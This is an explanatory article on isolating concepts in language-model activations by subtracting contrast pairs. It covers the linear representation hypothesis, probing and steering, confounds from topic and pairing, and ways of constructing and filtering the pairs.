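# Isolating concepts in neural network activations by contrasting inputs

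## Activations, directions and the idea of subtracting one input from another

For each word or word fragment in a text, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These encode what the model has extracted from the text so far, such as its language, its tone or the gender of the person it describes. People can rarely identify a concept by looking at the numbers, because a concept is usually spread over many numbers and each number contributes to many concepts. A common way to find a concept is to run the model on a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in that concept and in as little else as possible, and subtract one activation from the other. Much of what the inputs share cancels, so the difference is an estimate of the concept's direction. Researchers use such directions to detect the concept in new text or to make a model express it more or less strongly.

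### From text to activations

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they process text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow or a point in space. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and further arithmetic transforms the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

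Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. If the vector is h when it enters a layer, the layer computes an update u and passes on h + u. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has the same number of entries at every layer, and if researchers add a vector of their own at one layer, it passes to the later layers like any other update.

An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. In current language models, this vector often has more than a thousand numbers. Activation space is the space of all values it could take. A word's activation changes with its context, as its meaning does. For example, "bad" is not a complaint in "not too bad actually", and "Gift" means poison in a German sentence. Early layers tend to carry grammar and local meaning, while middle and later layers tend to carry more abstract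 content, so a claim about "the activation for this sentence" is incomplete without a layer and a token.

### Measuring along a direction

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A text with the concept gives (4, 3), and its counterpart without it gives (1, −1). Subtracting the second from the first, coordinate by coordinate, gives (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by 5 gives d = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1.

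The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The dot product with d is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 for the text with the concept and −0.2 for its counterpart. Because d has length one, these numbers measure how far each activation extends along d. Multiplying d by 4.8 gives (2.88, 3.84), the projection of (4, 3) onto d. The remainder, (1.12, −0.84), is perpendicular to d because its dot product with d is zero. Projection thus splits an activation into a part along the concept direction and a part perpendicular to it.

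Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Here it is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Doubling the activation to (8, 6) doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine similarity. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Random directions are usually much closer to perpendicular in a high-dimensional space than in two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.016 away from zero, so chance alone would produce a near-zero cosine between two concept directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that this observation weakened earlier claims that models keep unrelated concepts at right angles.

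### The linear representation hypothesis

Subtraction yields a useful direction only if the network represents the concept as a direction. The assumption that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularised the version in which neural networks represent features of the input (roughly, the concepts discussed above) as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method.

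The hypothesis has a weak version, which covers only some of the features a network uses, and a strong version, which covers all of them. A single solid counterexample would refute the strong version, and the best-known candidate is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week and the months in order around circles. They also checked that such a circle is not just two separate one-dimensional features, as latitude and longitude could be. The two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, so a point at the far right cannot also be at the top. Experiments that altered the circular part of the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circle to add days to a weekday.

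Averaging differences between activations gives no direction for the concept "one day later" when the pairs cover the whole week. The differences are Tuesday minus Monday, Wednesday minus Tuesday, and so on round to Monday minus Sunday. Each day's activation is added once and subtracted once, so the seven differences sum to zero and so does their average.

Researchers still disagree about how much the circle damages the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in a looser sense, since it lies in a flat plane. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), circles like that of the months can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features, in which case they need not count against the hypothesis. The circle may also not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found that Llama-3.1-8B behaves as if it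 held seven separate states. Stating a clock time moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing the activation towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The seven states look rather like seven directions, one per day, so "Monday" may well have a direction even though there is none for "one day later".

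The weak version is harder to refute, because when a concept fails, a defender can always reply that it was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to be about one model, one place in it, one feature and one dataset. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the exact feature matters. Linear classifiers trained on its activations could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but could tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

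With those things fixed, the hypothesis can fail in two ways. If no linear rule recovers the concept from the activations with acceptable accuracy, the concept is not linearly represented there. If a rule does recover it, but changing the activation accordingly does not change the model's output, the representation exists but the model does not use it in that form. Results so far are mixed. Linear rules capture the relation between countries and their capitals but not the one between companies and their chief executives. Merullo and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, found that linearity tends to appear where the two names often occur together in the training text. Braun judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some concepts well. The method is therefore worth trying on any given concept, but it may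 not work.

### Probing and steering

A probe is a simple classifier or score that detects or measures a concept from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. Projecting an activation onto a concept direction is a linear probe. The weights can come from training on labelled examples or directly from a difference between activations. If a linear probe works on new inputs, it shows that a linear rule can recover the information from the activations, but not whether the network uses that information.

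Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h at some layer while the model runs, and the later layers compute from the altered vector h + αv. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign determines whether the concept is increased or decreased. If the output changes as expected, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish because it only reads activations.

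*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In the two-number example, the difference (3, 4) and the probe weights (0.6, 0.8) point the same way. If we express the first coordinate in units a tenth of the size and adjust the rest of the network so that it computes exactly what it did before, the difference becomes (30, 4), and the weights must become (0.06, 0.8) to give the same scores. The cosine between the two drops from 1 to about 0.21, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Inside attention, the vectors that match tokens with one another can be rescaled freely in this way. The residual stream doesn't allow this particular rescaling, so cosines are more reliable there, but they still depend on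 a choice of geometry that most papers don't state.

### History: word vectors, images, language models

Before today's language models, earlier systems gave each word one vector, the same in every sentence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took such vectors from a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, and noticed that word pairs in the same relation differed by roughly the same amount in the same direction: apple minus apples was close to car minus cars. They could therefore complete analogies with arithmetic. For "man is to woman as king is to...", they subtracted the vector for man from the vector for king, added the vector for woman, and got a vector very close to queen. The method's answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. On 8,000 grammatical analogies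 of the type "good is to better as rough is to...", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would score a small fraction of one percent. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) repeated the king and queen example and introduced network designs meant to preserve such regularities.

Consistent differences between words did exist, but they were patchier than the king and queen example suggests. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) pointed out that most studies exclude the question's own three words as possible answers. Without that rule, the word nearest to the result was the starting word (king, in the example) in 93% of cases. For plurals, choosing the starting word's nearest neighbour, with no subtraction, was right 70% of the time. Results also depended on the test. GloVe, another set of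 word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogies, but Lee and colleagues note that it fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, combined many pairs into one direction. They used 300-number word vectors trained on Google News text, in which the arithmetic that gives queen also produces the analogy in their title. To remove such stereotypes, they first needed a direction for gender, so they took ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They found that the ten differences "are not parallel in practice", because each pair has its own associations, words have second meanings (such as "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation"), and any finite body of text adds noise. They therefore ran principal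 component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first component explained most of the variance. For comparison, they drew ten random vectors a thousand times, and the variance explained fell only gradually from one component to the next.

Ten differences are a small basis for a general lesson. The random comparison makes it unlikely that the dominant component arose by chance, but it doesn't show whether ten other pairs would have produced the same one, and three of these ten are forms of the same two pronouns. Words outside the set provide some support. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, then sorted each word by which member of a pair lay closer to it. Depending on the pair, this classified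 75 to 93% of the words correctly. The difference between she and he captured stereotypes as well as gender, placing homemaker and nurse near one end of a scale and captain and philosopher near the other.

Researchers working on images found similar directions by training classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to know, for instance, how much stripes matter when a network labels a picture "zebra". They recorded the network's activations at some layer for pictures of striped things and for random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary the "concept activation vector" for stripes. For each zebra picture, they computed whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's zebra score, and they reported the fraction of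 pictures for which it would. Because even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts for which this fraction did not differ reliably from one half.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured a further weakness of taking a concept's direction from a classifier's weights. Training favors the weights that best separate the groups, even if some of them only offset unrelated variation, and this can turn the direction away from the concept. The researchers added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so that they could compute the true direction. The difference between the two group averages aligned with it better than the classifier's weights did, in every convolutional layer of the network and on all three datasets, although the classifier was better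 at telling the groups apart.

Researchers began applying the approach to the activations of large language models in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors by optimisation rather than subtraction. The same year, researchers used contrast-consistent search to look for a truth direction in unlabelled pairs of statements. Turner and colleagues then derived a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, and later work extended this to whole datasets of pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025) explain in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that even king and queen make an ambiguous contrast, since the pair could stand for male and female, for words beginning with k and q, or for neighbouring playing cards. They add that truthfulness has no such word pair, because no single word in "The earth is flat" makes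 the sentence false. With whole prompts, a true statement can be contrasted with a false one, but the prompts can also differ in length, wording and topic, and the subtraction picks up those differences along with the truth.

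## What the subtraction cancels and what it leaves

Subtraction isolates a concept only if everything else is the same on both sides and the concept adds the same vector in every text. A simple additive model shows what goes wrong when either condition fails.

### An activation as a sum

Let x stand for everything about an input except the concept, and let c be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. We can then write the activation as

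h(x, c) = b(x) + c·v + i(x, c) + e

Here b(x) is the background (the contribution of topic, wording, length and position) and v is the concept direction. The interaction i(x, c) is any effect the concept has in this context beyond adding v. The last term, e, is noise. A network usually computes the same activation each time it reads the same text, so noise here mostly means small incidental differences in wording that x doesn't include.

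Subtracting the two members of a contrast pair, term by term, gives

h(x, 1) − h(x, 0) = [b(x) − b(x)] + v + [i(x, 1) − i(x, 0)] + [e₁ − e₀]

Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other cancels their shared background exactly, however large it is, but doesn't cancel the noise. If the noise in the two activations is independent, the variances add, so one difference has twice the noise variance of a single activation, and only averaging over many pairs reduces it. If the interaction is zero and the noise averages out, the result is v.

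With the interaction term i included, the equation holds for any network, because we can always choose i to make the two sides equal. The method's main assumption is that i is small. The equation also doesn't determine how to divide the concept's effect between v and i. The usual convention is to let v be the average effect over the contexts in the dataset, so that the interactions average to zero. This makes v depend on those contexts, so a politeness direction computed from emails could differ from one computed from courtroom transcripts even if every pair were perfectly matched.

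Song and Zhong (2023) split activations this way in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. In several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, they wrote each activation as the sum of an overall average, a part for the token's position, a part for the text it belongs to, and a remainder. The text parts clustered by topic. In GPT-2, their average cosine was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. The position and text parts were nearly perpendicular in GPT-2 (average cosine about 0.05), but less so in Llama 2 (0.19 to 0.32). Topic and position are therefore measurable parts of the background, and subtraction will not cancel the background cleanly if the two inputs differ in either.

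Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* that activations are not centred at zero, so a component common to all words dominates the cosine similarity between any two of them. To get a direction for "Jupiter", they subtracted the average activation of 100 other words, which removes this common component. Subtracting this average can't remove a background specific to one topic, because that requires a contrasting input on the same topic.

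### Three topics and one concept

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the concept adds (1, 2), and texts come from three topics with backgrounds (6, 0), (−4, 2) and (1, −5). There is no interaction between concept and topic, and no noise. The last column of the table shows the result of subtracting a text on a different topic: topic 2 from topic 1, topic 3 from topic 2, and topic 1 from topic 3.

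| Topic | Without the concept | With the concept | Difference, same topic | Difference, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | (7, 2) | (1, 2) | (11, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 2) | (−3, 4) | (1, 2) | (−4, 9) |
| 3 | (1, −5) | (2, −3) | (1, 2) | (−4, −3) |
| Average | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Subtracting within each matched pair gives exactly (1, 2), although the concept is a small part of what varies in these data. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that splits the total variation of two pooled groups into the spread within each group and the separation between their averages. For the six activations in the table, the separation accounts for less than 5% of the total, and topic accounts for the rest.

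Now suppose the topics do not match. The texts with the concept come from topics 1, 1 and 3, and those without it from topics 2, 2 and 3. The group averages are (5.33, 0.33) and (−2.33, −0.33), and their difference is (7.67, 0.67). Its cosine with the concept vector is only 0.52. Subtracting the true concept vector, (1, 2), leaves an error of (6.67, −1.33), which is two thirds of the difference between topics 1 and 2. Steering with this vector would mostly push the model from topic 2 towards topic 1.

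If a researcher drew the topics at random for each side, the error would have no preferred direction and would shrink as the dataset grew, but slowly. With these backgrounds, it takes about a thousand texts per side to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the concept's length. If the concept is more common in topic 1, more data does not help, because the average converges to the wrong vector. The same problem can arise from length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, which *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists as other ways the two sides often differ.

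The background of a new text still contributes to its score, even when the direction is perfect. The dot product with (1, 2) is 6 for the topic 1 text without the concept and 5 for the topic 2 text with it, so no single threshold classifies both correctly. The subtraction cancelled the topic when we estimated the direction because each text was paired with another on the same topic, but a new text has no paired text to subtract.

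### Why re-pairing leaves the average unchanged

In the table, the shuffled differences look nothing like the concept, yet their average is again (1, 2). This is true of any dataset. Call the activations with the concept p₁ to pₙ and those without it q₁ to qₙ. Then

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ qᵢ

The mean of the paired differences (left side) equals the difference of the two group means (right side). Pairing each p with a different q only changes the order in which we add up the q's, so the result is the same. A researcher who has two groups of activations but no record of the pairs can still compute the mean difference exactly.

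The proof requires every activation to count equally, and some methods break this condition by design. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each token's activation from the positive texts to the negative activation with the highest cosine similarity. The aim is to pair similar tokens so that only their context differs. Several positive activations may match the same negative activation while other negatives go unused, so the average can change.

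Matching after the fact is limited by which partners are available, as the mismatched groups above show. All three texts with the concept have the same nearest partner, the topic 3 text without it, and the average difference becomes (4.33, 5.33). Its cosine with the concept rises from 0.52 to 0.98, but mostly by luck. No topic 1 text without the concept was available, so two of the three differences still contain the whole gap between topics 1 and 3, which is (5, 5) and happens to point roughly the same way as the concept.

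Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is optimal in a specific sense. They look for the one vector v that, when added to each negative activation, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner, measured by average squared distance. Write d for a per-sample difference and m for the mean difference. The average squared distance then splits into two parts:

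average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

The first part does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v equals m, so the mean difference is the best single shift. The remaining error is the spread of the individual differences around that mean. Im and Li note that this guarantee is about the average, not any particular sample.

The result holds for every set of pairs, including badly matched ones. For the mismatched groups above, the best single shift is (7.67, 0.67), which is mostly topic. No other constant vector moves one group onto the other more closely, but that does not mean this vector represents the concept. For it to represent the concept, Im and Li's idealised case would have to hold, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same fixed vector.

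### What pairing does add

Writing each text in two versions helps because it puts the same topics, in the same proportions, on both sides. Re-pairing the texts doesn't change the average. The balance comes from how the texts were written, so it doesn't depend on subtracting them in pairs.

The same balance reduces sampling noise. The covariance of a set of vectors records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. For paired activations,

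Cov(p − q) = Cov(p) + Cov(q) − Cov(p, q) − Cov(q, p)

The last two terms are the cross-covariances, which measure how the two partners vary together. For an average over n pairs, we divide every term by n. If the partners come from unrelated texts, the cross-covariances are zero and the two covariances add. If they share a background and there is no interaction, each covariance is Cov(b) + Cov(e) and each cross-covariance is Cov(b). All the variation due to topic then cancels, leaving 2·Cov(e).

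Real pairs fall between these extremes. Researchers who evaluate AI models use the same formula for single scores instead of vectors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models on the same questions and gives an example where this cuts the variance by a third. Pairing helps more when the partners remain more alike. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how models' scores changed when images were altered. For digital corruptions, the variance with pairing was about a third of the variance without it. For the most extreme alterations, the two variances were nearly equal. These results are about scores, but the formula suggests that with activations, too, a light edit to a text should keep more of the benefit of pairing than a complete rewrite.

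Pairing also matters for judging how precise an average is. Both columns of differences in the table have the correct average, but the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for the matched differences and about 6.2 for the shuffled ones, which is nearly three times the length of the concept vector.

Finally, with correct pairs, the spread of the individual differences indicates whether one direction fits every text. If it does, the differences should all be similar. Braun points out that their average cosine with the mean difference depends on the pairing, even though the mean difference does not. In the table, that average is 1 for the matched differences and about 0.06 for the shuffled ones. Another measure of spread is the average length of the individual differences divided by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 when the differences are identical and rises as their directions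 diverge. It is 3.9 for the shuffled column.

Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat to compute such statistics for 36 datasets of behaviours, including preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The differences pointed in similar directions in some datasets but were widely scattered in others, with some at right angles to their dataset's average. The behaviours in the scattered datasets were also harder to steer.

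Scatter alone does not identify its cause, because the differences can vary even when the behaviour adds the same vector to every pair. Many of Braun's pairs consist of one multiple-choice question followed by the answer A in one version and B in the other. The activation is taken at the answer letter, so the difference contains the contrast between the letters as well as the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour adds (1, 2) and changing the letter from A to B adds (3, 0). When B expresses the behaviour, the difference is (4, 2), and when A does, it is (−2, 2). If the two cases are equally common, the letter contributions cancel and the mean is (1, 2), although no individual difference points in that direction.

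### When a concept depends on its context

An interaction also makes the differences vary, but it does so by changing the concept's own contribution from text to text. For instance, politeness may soften a request and add an apology to a refusal, and a model may represent the two with different vectors. Suppose a concept adds (1, 2) in texts on one topic and (1, −2) in texts on another. With equal numbers of each, the mean difference is (1, 0), which is 63 degrees away from both contributions and less than half as long as either. Collecting more pairs would only make the estimate of (1, 0) more precise. The average can even be zero, as it is for the concept "one day later" when the pairs cover the whole week.

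Interactions seem to be common in language models. The most detailed evidence comes from *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 20 concepts, from "humorous" and "evil" to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. It tested three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Each model answered every question under both instructions of every pair, which gave 500 activation differences per concept at each layer.

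They scaled each difference to length one, so that only its direction counted, and used analysis of variance to separate the sources of variation. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variance and the choice of instruction pair for 16%. The remaining 42% came from particular combinations of question and instructions. Because the analysis starts from differences, anything a question adds equally to both answers has already cancelled, so the 42% for questions is an interaction between concept and background in the equation above. Robertson and colleagues call the averaged vector "a poor compromise" when the instruction pairs give similar directions on each question but the shared direction changes from one question to the next.

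These percentages are easy to over-read, for several reasons:

- They are shares of the disagreement, so they do not show how large the disagreement is compared with the direction the differences have in common.
- Each question's average rests on only five differences. If the 500 directions had varied purely at random, questions would still have accounted for about 20% of the variance. The observed figure is roughly twice that.
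- There is only one difference for each combination of question and instructions, so the second 42% mixes interaction with noise.
- The activations are averages over the model's answers, and a humorous answer about gardening uses different words from a serious one. Some of what looks like interaction may be background that failed to cancel.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because concepts with a large question effect in one model tended to have a large one in the others, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.87. "Humorous" and "sycophantic" depended strongly on the question in all three models, while "hallucinating" and "moralizing" were comparatively stable. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from how models represent the concept. But all three models used the same 20 definitions, so some of the agreement could come from the prompts.

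Better instructions do not seem to solve the problem. For eight concepts in one model, the researchers gave less weight to instruction pairs that behaved inconsistently across questions. The vectors barely changed, with cosines above 0.99 between old and new. The researchers also computed the direction along which the questions' averages differed most. It was almost perpendicular to the mean difference, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.12, and steering with it lowered a combined score for concept expression and coherence by 18.8 points on a 100-point scale.

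*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the disagreement differently. It proposes that every concept has one fixed direction, but the two texts in a pair usually differ in several concepts at once. The difference between their activations is then a weighted sum of those concepts' directions, with weights that vary from pair to pair. For example, a joke may add informality in one pair and exaggeration in another. The directions also overlap, because a space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may represent more than d concepts.

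If other concepts change along with the target, more carefully written pairs should make the differences more similar, but if the target's own direction changes with context, the differences will vary even with perfect pairs. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. We can't tell from the differences alone how much each contributes because, as Gao and colleagues show, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector.

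A researcher can test whether one direction is adequate. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes ways to do this for social scientists who want to vary one property of a text, such as its respectfulness. The method assumes that the concept is the main systematic change across pairs and that incidental changes average out. It includes tests that can reject these assumptions. One test splits the pairs into random halves, estimates the concept from each half and compares the results. Another groups the pairs by template or subject area and compares the groups.

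Only the second test detects interactions well. In the example with contributions of (1, 2) and (1, −2), two large random halves would contain the same mixture of topics, so both would give roughly (1, 0) and the result would appear confirmed. Splitting by topic would give two directions 127 degrees apart. Sood's procedure can conclude that a model has no clean, low-dimensional representation of the concept. Here a narrower conclusion would be enough, since each topic has its own perfectly consistent direction.

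## Making the contrast: the inputs and what is subtracted

Whether a difference vector captures the intended concept depends largely on how a researcher writes the contrasting inputs, which layer and tokens they read the activations from, and what they subtract. For example, they could contrast happy text with text that is sad, indifferent or about something else entirely, and each choice gives a different vector.

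### Five kinds of contrast pair

| Format | Example | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a template | "a person is happy" / "a person is sad" | All the other words | The word itself, with its spelling, frequency and other meanings |
| One question, two answers | A choice between money now and more money later, followed by A or by B | The question and its options | The answer's own tokens |
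| Opposite instructions, one question | "Be funny" or "Be serious", then "How do I repot a plant?" | The question | The wording of the instruction and of the model's reply |
| One prompt against one prompt | "I talk about weddings" / "I don't talk about weddings" | Most of the wording | Negation, length and the position of later words |
| Edited images | One scene, edited to make the person happier or sadder | Subject, pose, framing and background, if the edit works | Anything the editing model alters along with the expression |

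Averaging over many pairs cancels only those changes in the last column that vary from pair to pair.

Templates match the two inputs in a pair most closely, but they also produce the most repetitive pairs. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used templates for eight concepts, including emotion, age and size. A language model supplied varied subjects to make 100 pairs per concept. If every emotion pair contrasts "happy" with "sad", the average difference keeps everything that distinguishes those two words, whether or not it relates to emotion.

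Pairs that append different answers to the same question suit behaviours, because one answer can show the behaviour while the other doesn't. *AutoLexSteer* notes that most steering work relies on hand-designed contrasts, typically question-and-answer templates with an explicit answer label. Balancing the answer letters cancels their contribution to the vector, but the vocabulary of longer answers can still affect it.

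With opposite instructions, the model writes the answers instead of the researcher, so the activations come from text it would normally generate under each instruction. Robertson and colleagues built their 20 concepts this way, and persona vectors, which represent character traits, are built the same way. However, two replies to the same question may share hardly any words. Taking the activation just before the reply avoids this, but at that point the model has only read the instruction and not yet acted on it. Averaging over several differently worded instruction pairs helps reduce the effect of any one pair's wording.

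Closely matched prompts can cancel part of the target concept. In an example from Wybitul and colleagues, both prompts contain the word "weddings", so subtracting their activations removes some of the topic's contribution but not the negation's. With only one pair, all the incidental differences between the prompts also remain in the vector.

For images, Zeng and colleagues started from a generated scene and used an editing model to make two versions, one at each end of the concept. They instructed the model to keep the subject, pose, framing and background the same. Editing both versions was sensible, because if they had edited only one, any traces of the editing would have differed along with the concept. They inspected every pair and replaced the failed edits, which were fewer than 5%. Some other changes are unavoidable. For example, a larger object covers more of the picture, and making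 a person look happier may also brighten the lighting.

Word templates and edited images have different flaws, so comparing their vectors is informative. The researchers compared them in three models that generate text and images with the same weights. They added each vector to text tokens and to image tokens, then measured how often a judge model detected the intended change over a range of strengths. In the middle layers of UniAR, one of these models, vectors from text were on average 84% as effective on images as vectors from images. Vectors from images were 74% as effective on text as vectors from text.

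A vector that encoded only the spelling of "happy" shouldn't make a generated face look happier, so the templates must have captured more than spelling. The result doesn't extend to every concept. Vectors for left versus right failed in most settings, and size vectors from images had only about a third of the usual effect on text. In the other two models, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, probably because the image vectors were weak.

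### Letting language models write the pairs

Writing hundreds of matched texts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly leave it to language models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) describes one such dataset, the Rosetta Concept Pairs, which covers 17 concepts, such as sarcasm, urgency and deception. For each concept and topic, several language models independently wrote two passages in a similar style, one with the concept and one without it. Fourteen models from five companies took part, about 12 of them on a typical topic. A pair was kept only if all contributing models agreed on its label. Each concept has about 250 pairs, and each passage is 150–350 tokens long, far longer than a template sentence.

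Unanimous agreement did not guarantee good pairs. When 31 people rated a sample of 180 pairs, only 119 (66%) came out as clean. For 14 of the 17 concepts, at least 76% of ratings were favourable. Moral valence had the lowest share of favourable ratings, at 45%, and none of its ten sampled pairs came out as clean. The passages that should have been morally neutral described bad behaviour. Causation and deception had a milder version of the same problem.

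If several models all interpret "without the concept" as "with its opposite", their votes will agree, so voting won't reveal the mistake. A classifier won't reveal it either because, as Henry points out, a probe separates passages with opposite meanings perfectly. The resulting direction may be stable and precisely estimated but still run from bad to good rather than from neutral to moral.

The original dataset also had the two labels swapped in about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (unauthorised data transfer). If the concept adds the same vector v to every text, the mean difference under these labels is 0.28v − 0.72v = −0.44v, which points the wrong way and is less than half the correct length. Researchers who ignore a direction's sign and rescale it to length one, as Henry does, would see nothing unusual. Henry corrected the labels and extracted the concept again.

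Language models wrote all of these passages, so the pairs could reflect how such models write about a concept rather than the concept itself. Leaving out one model at a time didn't change the main results, so patterns specific to one model's writing are unlikely to explain them, but patterns shared by all 14 models still might. Henry proposes a comparison with pairs written by people but has not run it.

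*AutoLexSteer* treats constructing the contrast as the central problem in steering. It targets word meanings, which are hard to contrast because there is no natural pair of replies in which one expresses "bank" and the other doesn't. Its prompts instead give clues to a word, as in a guessing game. To contrast "bank" with "treasury", one prompt gives the clues money, finance, teller and account, and the other gives money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep the subject area the same, and the remaining clues point to one of the two words. Neither prompt contains the answer, and the distinguishing clues vary across pairs, so no single word should dominate the average.

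For each pair of words, GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists, and about 130 survived four filters:

- The first removed lists that contained either answer, a close synonym or an empty word such as "thing", as well as pairs that differed in length by more than two tokens.
- In the second, GPT-4o checked whether the clues fitted their words and the lists were balanced.
- For the third, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's own activations to tell the two sides apart. They dropped material that it could not separate well enough.
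- The last merged near-duplicates.

The length limit and the ban on answers address specific confounds. The classifier only confirms that the model represents some difference between the two sides. That difference may not be the intended one, as the moral valence pairs show.

The clue-based vectors worked much better than simpler vectors made by subtracting the two words' entries in the model's lookup table. A judge scored, from 0 to 2, how far sentence completions shifted towards the target word. In Llama-3.1-8B, on sentences that already suited the target, the clue-based vectors scored 1.28 and the lookup vectors 0.43. The lookup vectors also did far more damage to unrelated text. The comparison shows that it helps to read activations in context, where the model has computed a meaning, but it doesn't show how much the four filters contributed.

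A language model can also write the comparison texts after seeing what it needs to rule out. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) gave a model a database of activations and the texts that produced them. The model retrieves activations similar to an unexplained one, reads their texts and proposes a concept. It can then write new texts that resemble the retrieved ones on the surface but lack the proposed concept, and subtract their activations. For example, if the retrieved texts are all lists about music, lists about other subjects would help to isolate music.

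### Choosing a layer

The same pairs give a different vector at every layer. One common approach is to choose the layer where the two groups are easiest to tell apart, measured by

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two group averages, and s₊² and s₋² are the total variances within the groups, so S is the distance between the averages relative to the spread around them. But there may be no single best layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, computed S at every layer for seven concepts in 35 models and found that S often has several peaks.

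The direction also changes from layer to layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry divided each model into stretches of layers around the peaks of S and compared the direction at the start of each stretch with the direction at its end. The average cosine between them was 0.285 across 17 concepts and 29 models. Directions estimated from two halves of the same set of pairs at a single layer had a cosine of about 0.97 in most models tested, so a small sample is not the main reason for the low average. Noise may explain part of the gap, because the 0.97 comes from layers where the groups are well separated, and directions are harder to estimate at the start of a stretch. The average also depends on where the boundaries fall, since the direction can change more over a longer stretch.

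Henry expected directions to work better once they had stopped turning. Henry tested this by removing a direction from the activations and measuring how much harder it became to separate the two groups at the final layer. Directions taken just after a stretch of turning worked better than those taken at its peak in 341 of 493 cases (69%), but they also came from deeper layers. Compared with directions from other layers at a similar depth, they worked better in only 263 cases (53%), which is no better than chance, so the advantage seems to come from depth.

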